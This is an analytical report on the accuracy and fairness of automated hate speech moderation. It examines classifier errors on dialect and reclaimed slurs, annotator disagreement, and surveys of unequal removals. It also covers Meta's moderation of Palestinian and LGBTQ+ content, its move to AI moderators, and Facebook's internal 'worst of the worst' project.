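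*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of hate speech classifiers across languages. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, all from a single day in September 2022. For each language, the researchers chose the best classifier from among Perspective and several open ones. No threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a language model since succeeded by stronger ones, achieved high recall only with very low precision.

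Classifiers wrongly flag speech partly because hate speech is rare. It makes up 0.29% of tweets on average, so even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores. Other wrongly flagged tweets quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

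The classifiers performed particularly poorly in the non-European languages. In a simulation where software ranked tweets for human review, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. This difference reflects both the volume of tweets and the quality of detection. Training data cannot fully explain the classifiers' performance, because they did worse in English, the best-resourced language, than in several other European languages.

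Companies publish little about how their moderation services handle posts that mix languages. How well these services work on such posts is often unclear, according to *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a moderation system built for Singapore. The system's predecessor, a small classifier designed for local speech, could outperform systems based on language models on Singaporean text. A community's language may therefore need its own labeled examples, even if a general model nominally supports it.

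### Slurs without a known speaker

In another post from Chance and colleagues' collection, the writer exclaims that someone has "DOUBLED DOWN" and refers to him with the n-word. Perspective gave the post a high score for attacking an identity. Black annotators who imagined a Black author mostly did not want a moderation system to report it, but the text alone doesn't show who wrote it.

In a study from April 2026, Chance and colleagues examined how far members of a community agree about posts containing slurs that the community has reclaimed. They recruited participants through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people working in AI. Of 54 people who answered a screening survey, 21 completed the task, each judging posts with a slur reclaimed by their own community. Six people judged 100 posts containing the n-word, six judged 100 with the f-word (the anti-gay slur),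 and nine judged 100 with the b-word. The posts came from Twitter and existing hate-speech datasets, and the researchers favored those that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic.

For each post, annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author was an outsider. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 0.80 counts as high. The last two rows give the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

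| | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the use is derogatory | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on reporting, if the author is a member | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting, if the author is an outsider | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Perspective's average gap, if the author is a member | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Perspective's average gap, if the author is an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

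Only 11% to 13% of posts had unanimous agreement among annotators about whether a slur was reclaimed. Some disagreements came from missing context. For example, two people read a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other found it nonsensical. Interviews with seven annotators revealed deeper differences. One trans participant regarded the f-word as a term gay men had reclaimed, and did not feel entitled to use it.

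The study probably shows more disagreement than a sample of everyday posts would, because every post contained a slur, the annotators received no training, and some spoke English as a second language. The researchers do not claim that 21 people from AI networks represent their communities. But the participants disagreed even though they shared a professional field as well as an identity.

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to what annotators wanted if the author was not Black. None of the 100 posts scored below 0.40. Perspective also missed meanings that annotators recognized, such as the British use of the f-slur to mean a cigarette. This comparison treats Perspective's score as the probability that a person would report the post, which only approximates what the tool measures.

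Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models. In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such models on the same 300 posts, comparing each model's decisions with the annotators' majority view. Four models were general-purpose, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four were built for moderation. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

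WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every post that reclaimed a slur as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so testing it on social media posts was unfair in one sense, but a platform that adopted it would get the same result. All eight models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. *SLAyiNG* notes that toxicity classifiers can also misread queer slang other than reclaimed slurs.

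### What disagreement does to the correct label

Measuring a false positive rate requires a correct label for every post, and developers usually take the majority view of a few annotators as that label. When a community is divided, the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 60% of a community would permit a certain post, a random panel of five members would vote to permit it only 68% of the time and to remove it the other 32%. The platform would then count the same removal as correct or wrongful depending on which five people it had asked.

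Low agreement among annotators makes Chance and Chang's results harder to interpret. They conclude that models fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities, because nearly every model agreed with the annotators' majority vote on n-word posts less than chance would predict. The models did best on the b-word. But the annotators' agreement with each other about reclaimed use followed the same order, at 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. A model could identify reclaimed uses of the n-word accurately and still score near zero against a majority vote that is itself close to random. Perspective gave no n-word post a low score, which is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on how annotators voted.

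Adding annotators would make the majority label more stable, but it would not show that the minority is wrong. If four of six members would permit a post and two find it hateful, a classifier that matches the majority still contradicts a third of the panel. Chance and colleagues argue that developers should treat such disagreement as information about the community rather than as error. A platform could record that a third of members object, then decide how large a share justifies removal and whose objections count. These are policy choices, much like setting a threshold, and some members will still be overruled because a post must either stay up or come down.

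Annotators agreed most on whether a slur was used in a derogatory way, and they tended to treat derogatory posts the same way regardless of who wrote them. Disagreement over reclaimed slurs is therefore a poor reason to doubt labels for explicit attacks.

### Repairs and their cost in missed abuse

The simplest fix is to balance the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing identity words that the original data had associated with toxicity. They also trained a control model with the same number of random passages, to check that extra data alone did not explain any improvement. They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them abusive, which repeated the same wording with different identity words.

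Balancing reduced the differences in false positive rates between identity words by 29%, while the control slightly increased them. Balancing also reduced the differences in rates of missed abuse by 16%. On ordinary comments, the chance that the model would rank a toxic comment above a harmless one fell only from 96.0% to 95.9%. Balancing therefore seems to have done little harm, although these measures don't show whether the average rate of missed abuse rose at a given threshold. The method works only for words that developers think to include.

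Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives for text in the dialect, with only a minimal loss in hate-speech detection.

Another approach is to improve the labels by telling annotators which dialect they are reading. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Workers given no extra information rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Raters' beliefs matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which people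 with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

This fix may have led workers to excuse some real abuse. The extent is unknown because nobody independently judged which tweets were offensive. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also did not train a new classifier on the revised labels.

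Platforms could instead ask for labels from people with a closer connection to the targets of abuse. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, but the classifier trained on it still flagged 2.3% of Black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned ones. A community's own members may capture meanings that outsiders miss, but the disagreement in Chance and colleagues' study shows that their labels will not settle every case. If a classifier trained on the majority's labels allows a slur, members who experience it as an attack lose protection. The study did not train a classifier on its labels, so it does not estimate how much abuse such a system would miss.

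Software can also try to infer who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a system to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish tweets. It used each tweet and its author's profile to estimate whether the author was LGBTQ, and factored that estimate into its decision. The system performed about as well as a strong ordinary classifier, so the estimate brought no clear benefit. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities at all because it would support surveillance.

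A platform that moderates with language models can explain reclaimed speech in its policy text. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of the models that accept them. The F1 score for recognizing reclaimed posts, which combines precision and recall, rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations also began to repeat the wording of the definitions, whatever the models decided.

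Adding a sentence stating that reclaimed language does not violate the policy raised the F1 score of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to general leniency, although the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the model may have partly distinguished between the two. To the extent that both scores fell, the added sentence worked like a higher threshold, reducing wrong removals but letting more abuse through.

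## Unequal removals on working platforms

Tests on labeled text show which sentences a classifier gets wrong. But how often a platform removes a community's posts also depends on what the community's members write, who reports them and how the platform uses the classifier's scores. Platforms keep the records needed to study these removals, but outsiders rarely see them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys, complaints and company-commissioned reviews.

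### What American users report

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 adults in the United States whether a social media site had taken down any of their content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". They asked the same question about accounts. They recruited participants through Prolific, a survey recruitment company, and deliberately included many ethnic minorities, transgender and other LGBTQ people, and conservatives. The overall figures therefore don't describe Americans in general, but the sample allows comparisons between groups.

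| | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 29% | 12% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |

The researchers then adjusted for differences in age, gender, race, sexual orientation, income, education and politics. Transgender participants had 3.2 times the odds of losing content and 4.0 times the odds of losing an account, compared with other participants. Conservatives had 1.8 times the odds of losing content and 2.9 times the odds of losing an account, compared with moderates. Black participants had 2.5 times the odds of losing an account, compared with white participants (16% lost one, compared with 10%), but the difference in lost content was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no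 significant difference for gay, lesbian and bisexual people who were not transgender.

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for conservatives' odds of losing content runs from 1.04 to 3.01, and only 29 participants called themselves very conservative. The researchers also recruited more conservatives after an early look at the data suggested that this group lost a lot of content, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely.

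A second survey asked open-ended questions of people who had lost content or an account. Haimson and colleagues analyzed responses from 207 participants who were conservative, transgender or Black, some in more than one group. Two researchers sorted participants' descriptions by type of content and compared them with the platforms' rules as far as the details allowed. The table shows the share of each group that described losing each type of content.

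| | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims | 20.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 18.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Nudity or sexual content that broke the rules | 14.3% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| Permitted content that the site classed as "adult" | 2.9% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1.4% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
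| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |

One conservative participant wrote that he hated LGBT people, and objected that this was truth rather than hate speech. A transgender participant came out on Facebook and lost the post within an hour. Another lost pictures of cats that the site had classed as sexual content. A Black participant lost a post about what white supremacists had done to Black Americans.

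Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black participants mostly lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a gray area. If so, similar removal rates have different causes. Conservatives would have a higher base rate of rule-breaking posts, and moderation would be less precise for the other two groups.

The counts support this only in part. At most 31 of the 70 conservatives lost content that fell under false claims, prohibited nudity or hate speech. Another common category was content that was offensive "or allegedly so", which the researchers sometimes had too little information to judge. Only 14 of the 66 transgender participants lost permitted content that was classed as adult. The groups clearly lost different kinds of content, but the survey gives no precision figure for any group.

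Some of the sorting also depends on what the sorter considers fair. The researchers, who say they are all politically liberal, treat "Men are trash" as a gray area because it criticizes a more powerful group. Someone who thinks a hate speech rule should protect men and women equally would call the post a violation.

The survey has other limits. Participants reported only removals they disagreed with, so a group that is quicker to dispute decisions will appear to lose more content. The researchers did not see the posts or any proof that a site had removed them. They also counted people rather than posts, and people who post more often have more content that could be removed. The survey does not isolate automated moderation, since participants attributed about 23% of content removals to other users acting as moderators. Platforms have also changed their rules since the survey, most notably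 Meta in January 2025. Data on suspensions of conservative accounts do not depend on users' memories, so they are better suited to testing the political comparison.

A platform can avoid many of these problems by examining its own decisions. Haimson and colleagues cite a press account of 2019 research inside Facebook, which found that a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts would disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. Managers halted the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The removal ratio of 1.5 does not by itself show whether the system would have made more mistakes about Black users.

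### Arabic and Palestinian content

The most detailed public account of how moderation affected a single community concerns Palestinians. During fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups in May 2021, users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, which had access to company data that survey researchers lack.

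BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022) reports that Meta over-enforced its rules on Arabic content, relative to the number of users, and under-enforced them on Hebrew content. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It later introduced a Hebrew one. As a result of these errors, Arabic speakers had more permitted posts removed, and people attacked in Hebrew posts had less protection.

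Another reason was Meta's policy on dangerous organizations, which draws on US terrorism lists that include several Palestinian groups. Posts in Arabic were more likely to look like references to one of them. In one case, a contractor's employee put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. Al-Aqsa is a mosque in Jerusalem, but the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed group on one of the US lists, shares the name. The block hid the hashtag from search results.

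BSR found "various instances of unintentional bias" that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no intentional bias in the data it reviewed. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that Meta would carry out ten of the 21 recommendations and part of four more, was studying six, and had declined one.

The review is strong evidence of the gaps and what contributed to them, but its public version gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how large the gaps were. It also uses language as a proxy for community, but many Arabic speakers are not Palestinian, and Palestinians and their supporters also post in English.

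In December 2023 the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch published *Meta's Broken Promises*, a review of 1,050 cases of alleged censorship on Facebook and Instagram after the Hamas attack of October 7. People in more than 60 countries had submitted the cases, and most of the posts were in English. Meta had removed or suppressed peaceful content in support of Palestine in 1,049 cases and removed content in support of Israel in one.

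The 1,049-to-1 split among the cases does not show how much more often Meta removed one side's posts, because nobody knows how many posts each side published or how many people on each side knew that Human Rights Watch was collecting cases. The organization warns that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship. But because its staff reviewed what people submitted, the collection is good evidence that Meta suppressed peaceful posts in many countries. Most of the posts were in English, so a poor Arabic classifier cannot be the whole explanation.

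A written rule was part of the explanation. Meta removed posts that called anyone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", because it treated the word as praise. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found in its March 2024 opinion *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* that the word led to more removals than any other single word or phrase on Meta's platforms. Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or as victims of crime, and a news report may use it without praising anyone.

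The Board recommended ending the blanket ban. Under its proposal, Meta would remove a post containing the word only if the post broke another rule or included a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a call to take up arms or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Meta agreed to the change in July 2024. Under the old rule, removing a neutral news report that contained the word counted as a correct decision, so better software would still have removed it.

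Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, reports on 3,520 cases that people submitted to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights organization, between January 2021 and December 2025. Meta cited a rule in 1,144 of them, about a third, and in 654 of those (57%) the rule was its policy on dangerous organizations and individuals. Among journalists' cases in which 7amleh could identify the policy, the share was 71%. According to the study, Meta often treated people who documented or mourned killings as if they endorsed violence.

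These totals combine the years before and after the "shaheed" decision, so they don't show whether the change helped. 7amleh's director sees the findings as evidence of structural bias and racism. Establishing this would require comparing them with findings from other communities, since the same policy might dominate complaints from Kurdish or Tamil users, whose regions also have armed groups on terrorism lists. The figures do identify a policy worth checking first. In two-thirds of the cases, Meta cited no rule, so nobody could check its decision against one.

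### Meta's newer AI moderators

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years. Meta planned to deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. The older systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta also expects the new systems to adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures".

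Systems that could do this might correct some of older classifiers' misreadings of dialect and reclaimed slurs. In an early test, they caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, while reducing the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. That result is relevant to transgender users because sites have often classed their permitted posts as sexual. Meta said it was evaluating the systems to guard against bias, but it gave no separate figure for transgender users or any other community.

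AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the work for certain formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

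Meanwhile, queer and progressive organizations in the United States, Europe and Brazil were losing accounts, as Wells (2026) describes in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*. Club Cobra, a queer venue in Los Angeles, lost its Instagram page on New Year's Day, and by June around a dozen staff members and promoters connected with it and a sister club had lost theirs. Meta restored the clubs' pages in September, after the Los Angeles Times asked about them, but didn't explain the suspensions. In Brazil, at least five prominent queer accounts with a combined following of more than 1.7 million disappeared in May.

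Even a temporary suspension can be costly. The owner of Catch One, another Los Angeles nightclub, estimated that ticket sales fell by as much as 80% while the club could not promote its events on Facebook and Instagram as usual. The timing of a suspension also matters. In October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a protest movement against Donald Trump, on a day of nationwide protests shortly before the midterm elections. Meta apologized. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its suspensions so often affect queer and progressive accounts.

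A restored account suggests that the suspension was a mistake. But Meta restored many of these accounts only after a journalist or politician contacted the company, so the known restorations probably overrepresent people with connections and are little help in estimating how many others remain locked out.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Meta employees were worried about the shift to AI. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. They thought the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Employees can see problems that outsiders can't, but their accounts contain no error rates, and people whose colleagues have just lost their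 jobs may notice failures more readily than improvements.

Repro Uncensored, a nonprofit that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* (2026) reported that the group counted more than fifty suspensions of LGBTQ+ accounts in one week in late November.

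Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms, and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". It added that in its latest tests, the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations.

### Why the average does not answer the complaint

Meta's figures and its critics' claims can both be true. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 10,000 posts, including 500 by members of one small community, and an AI system judging the same material wrongly removes 8,700, or 13% fewer. If the improvement is the same for everyone, the community now has 435 posts wrongly removed. But the total would also be 8,700 if the community's wrongful removals doubled to 1,000 while everyone else's fell from 9,500 to 7,700. Moderation would then have become worse for the community, even though the overall improvement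 was the same.

The employees' concern about languages other than English fits this pattern, because a large gain in English could outweigh losses in many smaller languages. The average also depends on the types of violation. Many of the early successes Meta announced in March involved scams and impersonation, and better detection of these would improve the average without helping a system recognize a reclaimed slur.

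The phrase "13% fewer mistakes" could also refer to either a number or a rate. If it is a rate, a system that makes 20% more decisions than the people it replaces would still make about 4% more mistakes in total. Either way, the comparison is with human reviewers, who also misread dialects and reclaimed slurs. The figure also doesn't measure how easily users can get a mistake reversed, which was another of the employees' concerns.

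An average over time can also hide a problem. Meta discloses in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025, although the company's rate of mistakes was otherwise steady that quarter. A short failure on the day of a protest or an election could do serious harm and barely change a quarterly figure.

### Why a count of complaints does not prove it

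Repro Uncensored's count rose from an average of 17.5 takedowns a month in 2025 to 109.5 a month in early 2026, a little over sixfold. Suppose Meta wrongly took down a steady 350 accounts a month of the kind the group follows. The count would still have risen this much if the share of owners who reported their case had grown from 5% to about 31%.

Some growth in reporting is likely, because Repro Uncensored accepts cases through a public form and helps people recover their accounts, so more people have reason to contact it as it becomes better known. In December 2025, more than 50 organizations publicly accused Meta of restricting or removing queer, abortion-access and reproductive-health accounts, which may have alerted others to the issue. Women's Agenda's *Meta's crackdown on Australian LGBTQ+ accounts* reports that Repro Uncensored's founder believes the cases the group has documented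 in Australia are only a fraction of the total there. If so, which is plausible, the count depends heavily on how large that fraction is. A sixfold rise still makes a real increase in takedowns plausible and worth investigating.

Even a real increase would not prove that Meta treats these communities worse than others. That would require comparing them with other users, many of whom were also losing accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple in Portugal who lost an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers after Meta accused them of fraud. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. If wrongful bans rose sixfold for everyone, queer organizations would have a serious complaint about accuracy but no evidence of unequal treatment.

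The timing also doesn't show that the new AI caused the rise. Club Cobra lost its page more than two months before the March announcement. When the New York Times asked about five banned accounts in July, Meta said its older tools had banned all five. Some takedowns may start with an attack on the account rather than a moderation error. Hackers had seized the accounts of one community organizer whom Meta banned over alleged child exploitation material, and Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* documents organized attacks on activists' accounts.

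Complaints are more useful for finding out how moderation fails. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in its first case about a permanent account ban, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. Others said they could not find a way to appeal, or that they suspected software had also decided their appeal. An average error rate would not reveal any of these problems.

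There is no independent check of Meta's decisions about several communities that covers the posts and accounts it left alone as well as those it removed. The Board called for detailed public reports on account bans. Outsiders often cannot check even a single case. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between platforms and users in the EU, found that in the vast majority of suspension cases between April 2025 and March 2026, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed to review the decision.

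## Abuse and falsehoods that moderation misses

Malkia Devich-Cyril, a Black activist, ran two Black Lives Matter pages on Facebook in 2016 and gave them up after relentless harassment that included death threats. For years, Black users also complained that Facebook's software mistook their posts about racism for hate speech and blocked their accounts. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported both complaints in the Washington Post in 2021. The first is about too little protection from abuse and the second about too much removal, and correcting one can easily make the other worse.

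Facebook, for example, had decided not to let its software delete many slurs automatically, because the software couldn't easily tell an attack from friendly use of a reclaimed slur within a community. In the earlier hypothetical set of 10,000 posts containing an LGBTQ slur, leaving everything up would spare 2,429 permitted posts, including 845 by members of the group. It would also leave up 7,571 harmful posts, nearly all by outsiders, so members would see far more abuse.

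Under-protection is also harder to notice than wrongful removal, because a user whose post is removed can appeal, but there is no list of the attacks that software failed to catch.

### Facebook's "worst of the worst" project

Facebook researchers spent about two years comparing the hate speech that users found most harmful with what the company's software detected. In 2019 they showed 75 examples of hate speech from the platform to more than 10,000 users and asked which were the most harmful. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected resistance from executives, so they also sought the views of white conservatives in Southern states, who largely agreed with the ranking.

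In 2019, 55% of the content that Facebook users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people. Facebook's software was mostly finding other kinds of hate speech. According to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior, though the period this figure covers is unclear.

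The researchers identified several causes. Facebook's rules treated attacks on all racial groups alike, and its software took no action on many slurs. The software was also better at finding common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" than at finding rarer, more harmful posts.

Neither percentage measures recall. Suppose users post 90,000 mild insults about men and 10,000 attacks on minorities, and the software catches half of each. Then 90% of the removed posts would be insults about men, even though the software protected both groups equally well. The better evidence of under-protection is the researchers' finding that the software consistently failed to remove the most derogatory racist posts, but Dwoskin and colleagues give no recall figure for any group.

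In December 2019 the researchers proposed that the software automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: people who are Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of multiple races. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone, and users could report other posts for a moderator to review. The researchers hoped to add more groups once they had retrained the software.

Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020, objecting that it protected a few groups and left out others, such as women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist because they considered hate aimed at transgender people an expression of opinion. Facebook's spokesman said Kaplan objected to the kinds of hate speech that the software would stop deleting, such as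 contempt for multiracial people, although the reported proposal covered that group.

The executives did approve one change, which was to stop automatically removing content aimed at white people, men and Americans. This probably helped some minority users keep their own posts up, since some transgender and Black participants in the US survey had lost posts criticizing a dominant group. But the change alone did not catch any more attacks on minorities. Suppose the software had been removing 900 insults about white people and men and 100 attacks on minorities. After the change, it would remove only the 100 attacks, so the share of removals that protected minorities would rise from 10% to 100%, but minorities would see as much abuse as before.

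Outsiders had little chance of discovering any of this. Laura Murphy, who led a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned, said the company told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. The newspaper's account relies on internal documents and anonymous sources, but Facebook confirmed that the project existed and that the company had adopted only parts of it.

### The argument for neutrality

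The executives' objection has some force. Under the proposal, a woman who received a degrading comment would have had less automatic protection than a Muslim man who received a similar one, purely because of their groups. A fixed list also works poorly for a global platform, since Hindus, for example, are a vulnerable minority in Bangladesh and the large majority in India. And users may not want a company to have the power to choose which groups deserve protection, especially if the choice can change with the company's politics.

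David Brody, a lawyer at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, replied that Facebook already had its "thumb on the scale", because its software disproportionately protected white users and exposed Black users. On this view, the system was neutral only in its wording, and keeping it also meant choosing whom to protect.

A platform could address much of the executives' objection by judging attacks by their severity instead of their target. The earlier threshold of 0.8 follows from assuming that a wrong removal does four times as much harm as a missed violation. If missing a dehumanizing attack does as much harm as a wrong removal, the threshold for that kind of post falls to 0.5, whoever the target is.

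Such a rule would cover the violent comment about white people that users ranked among the ten worst. Judging by that ranking, it would mostly protect minorities, and the agreement of white conservatives suggests a severity scale could win broad support. The conflict with speakers would remain, because a lower threshold for slurs would also take down more reclaimed uses unless the software could tell them apart from abuse.

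### Whose judgments count as the standard

A severity scale depends on who supplies the judgments. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, tested how much, using 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The raters were 16,221 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said that it should stay up, that it should come down or that it depended on the context.

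About five people rated each comment, so Chen and Lee could compare different groups' answers to the same comment. They adjusted for age, education and politics, and counted only unconditional requests for removal. Women asked for removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents asked 33% of the time and others 31%. Asian respondents asked 39% of the time, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more often than white respondents.

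These percentages come only from comments that divided the raters, because groups can't differ on a comment that everyone rated the same way. Across all the ratings, people asked for removal just 15% of the time. The order of the racial groups is also uncertain. In the study's regression table, Black respondents had the highest odds of requesting removal, about 59% higher than white respondents', while Asian respondents' odds were 34% higher than white respondents'.

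The groups also differed in what they wanted done about comments they found equally toxic. Women gave slightly lower toxicity ratings than men but asked for removal more often.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the raters. For each comment, the simulation picked one team member who had rated it and followed that person's decision. They then used each group's ratings to calculate how much the removals lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments. For example, if a group rates four comments 0, 1, 3 and 4, the average is 2. Removing the comment rated 4 lowers the average by 33%, to 1.33, while removing the comment rated 3 lowers it by only 17%, to 1.67.

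Groups were better protected when more of the moderators were like them. As the share of men on the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a team that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a team that matched Reddit's volunteer moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

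Even a representative team of moderators benefited some groups less than others. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group on every realistic team, between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users' reduction matched that of other users only when about 40% of the moderators were LGB, compared with 6% of the population. When a majority of five moderators had to agree, about 70% had to be LGB.

The way the simulation works exaggerates some of these effects. Of the comments rated by any Hispanic respondent, 93% had only one Hispanic rating. If that respondent was also the moderator, one person both decided whether to remove the comment and supplied the whole group's opinion of it. When the team had few Hispanic members, the reduction for Hispanic users fell by 11 or 12 percentage points, from 26.6% to about 15%. In a second version, where a model predicted the decisions of people who had not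 rated a comment, it fell by only 3 or 4 points. The results for women changed much less, and Black and LGB users remained the least protected under all seven decision rules that Chen and Lee tried.

"Protection" in this study means seeing fewer comments that one's group finds toxic, whoever those comments attack. The results show that a majority vote can disadvantage a small group without any prejudice in the software. They are not estimates for any real platform, and the raters were not applying a platform's rules.

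Chen and Lee suggest jury learning, in which developers specify the mix of people whose judgments a classifier should imitate. A platform could give Black or LGB raters more weight than their share of the population. It would then remove some posts that most users would allow, and the simulation does not include this harm to speakers. The platform would also have to deal with disagreement within each group, which was considerable in the research on reclaimed slurs.

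Moderation misses some harmful speech because outsiders don't recognize it as harmful. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities to collect 132 examples of speech that belittles or misrepresents them without open hostility. The participants explained why each example was hurtful. When GPT-4 assessed a post, the researchers' software added related explanations to the prompt, which made the model's responses more accurate about the context.

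GPT-4 is much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may need less help. The tool gives feedback on posts instead of removing them. This seems wise, because much of what the participants found hurtful would not break an ordinary hate speech rule, and a platform that banned it could also ban criticism of religion.

### How a falsehood about a minority escapes a fact-check

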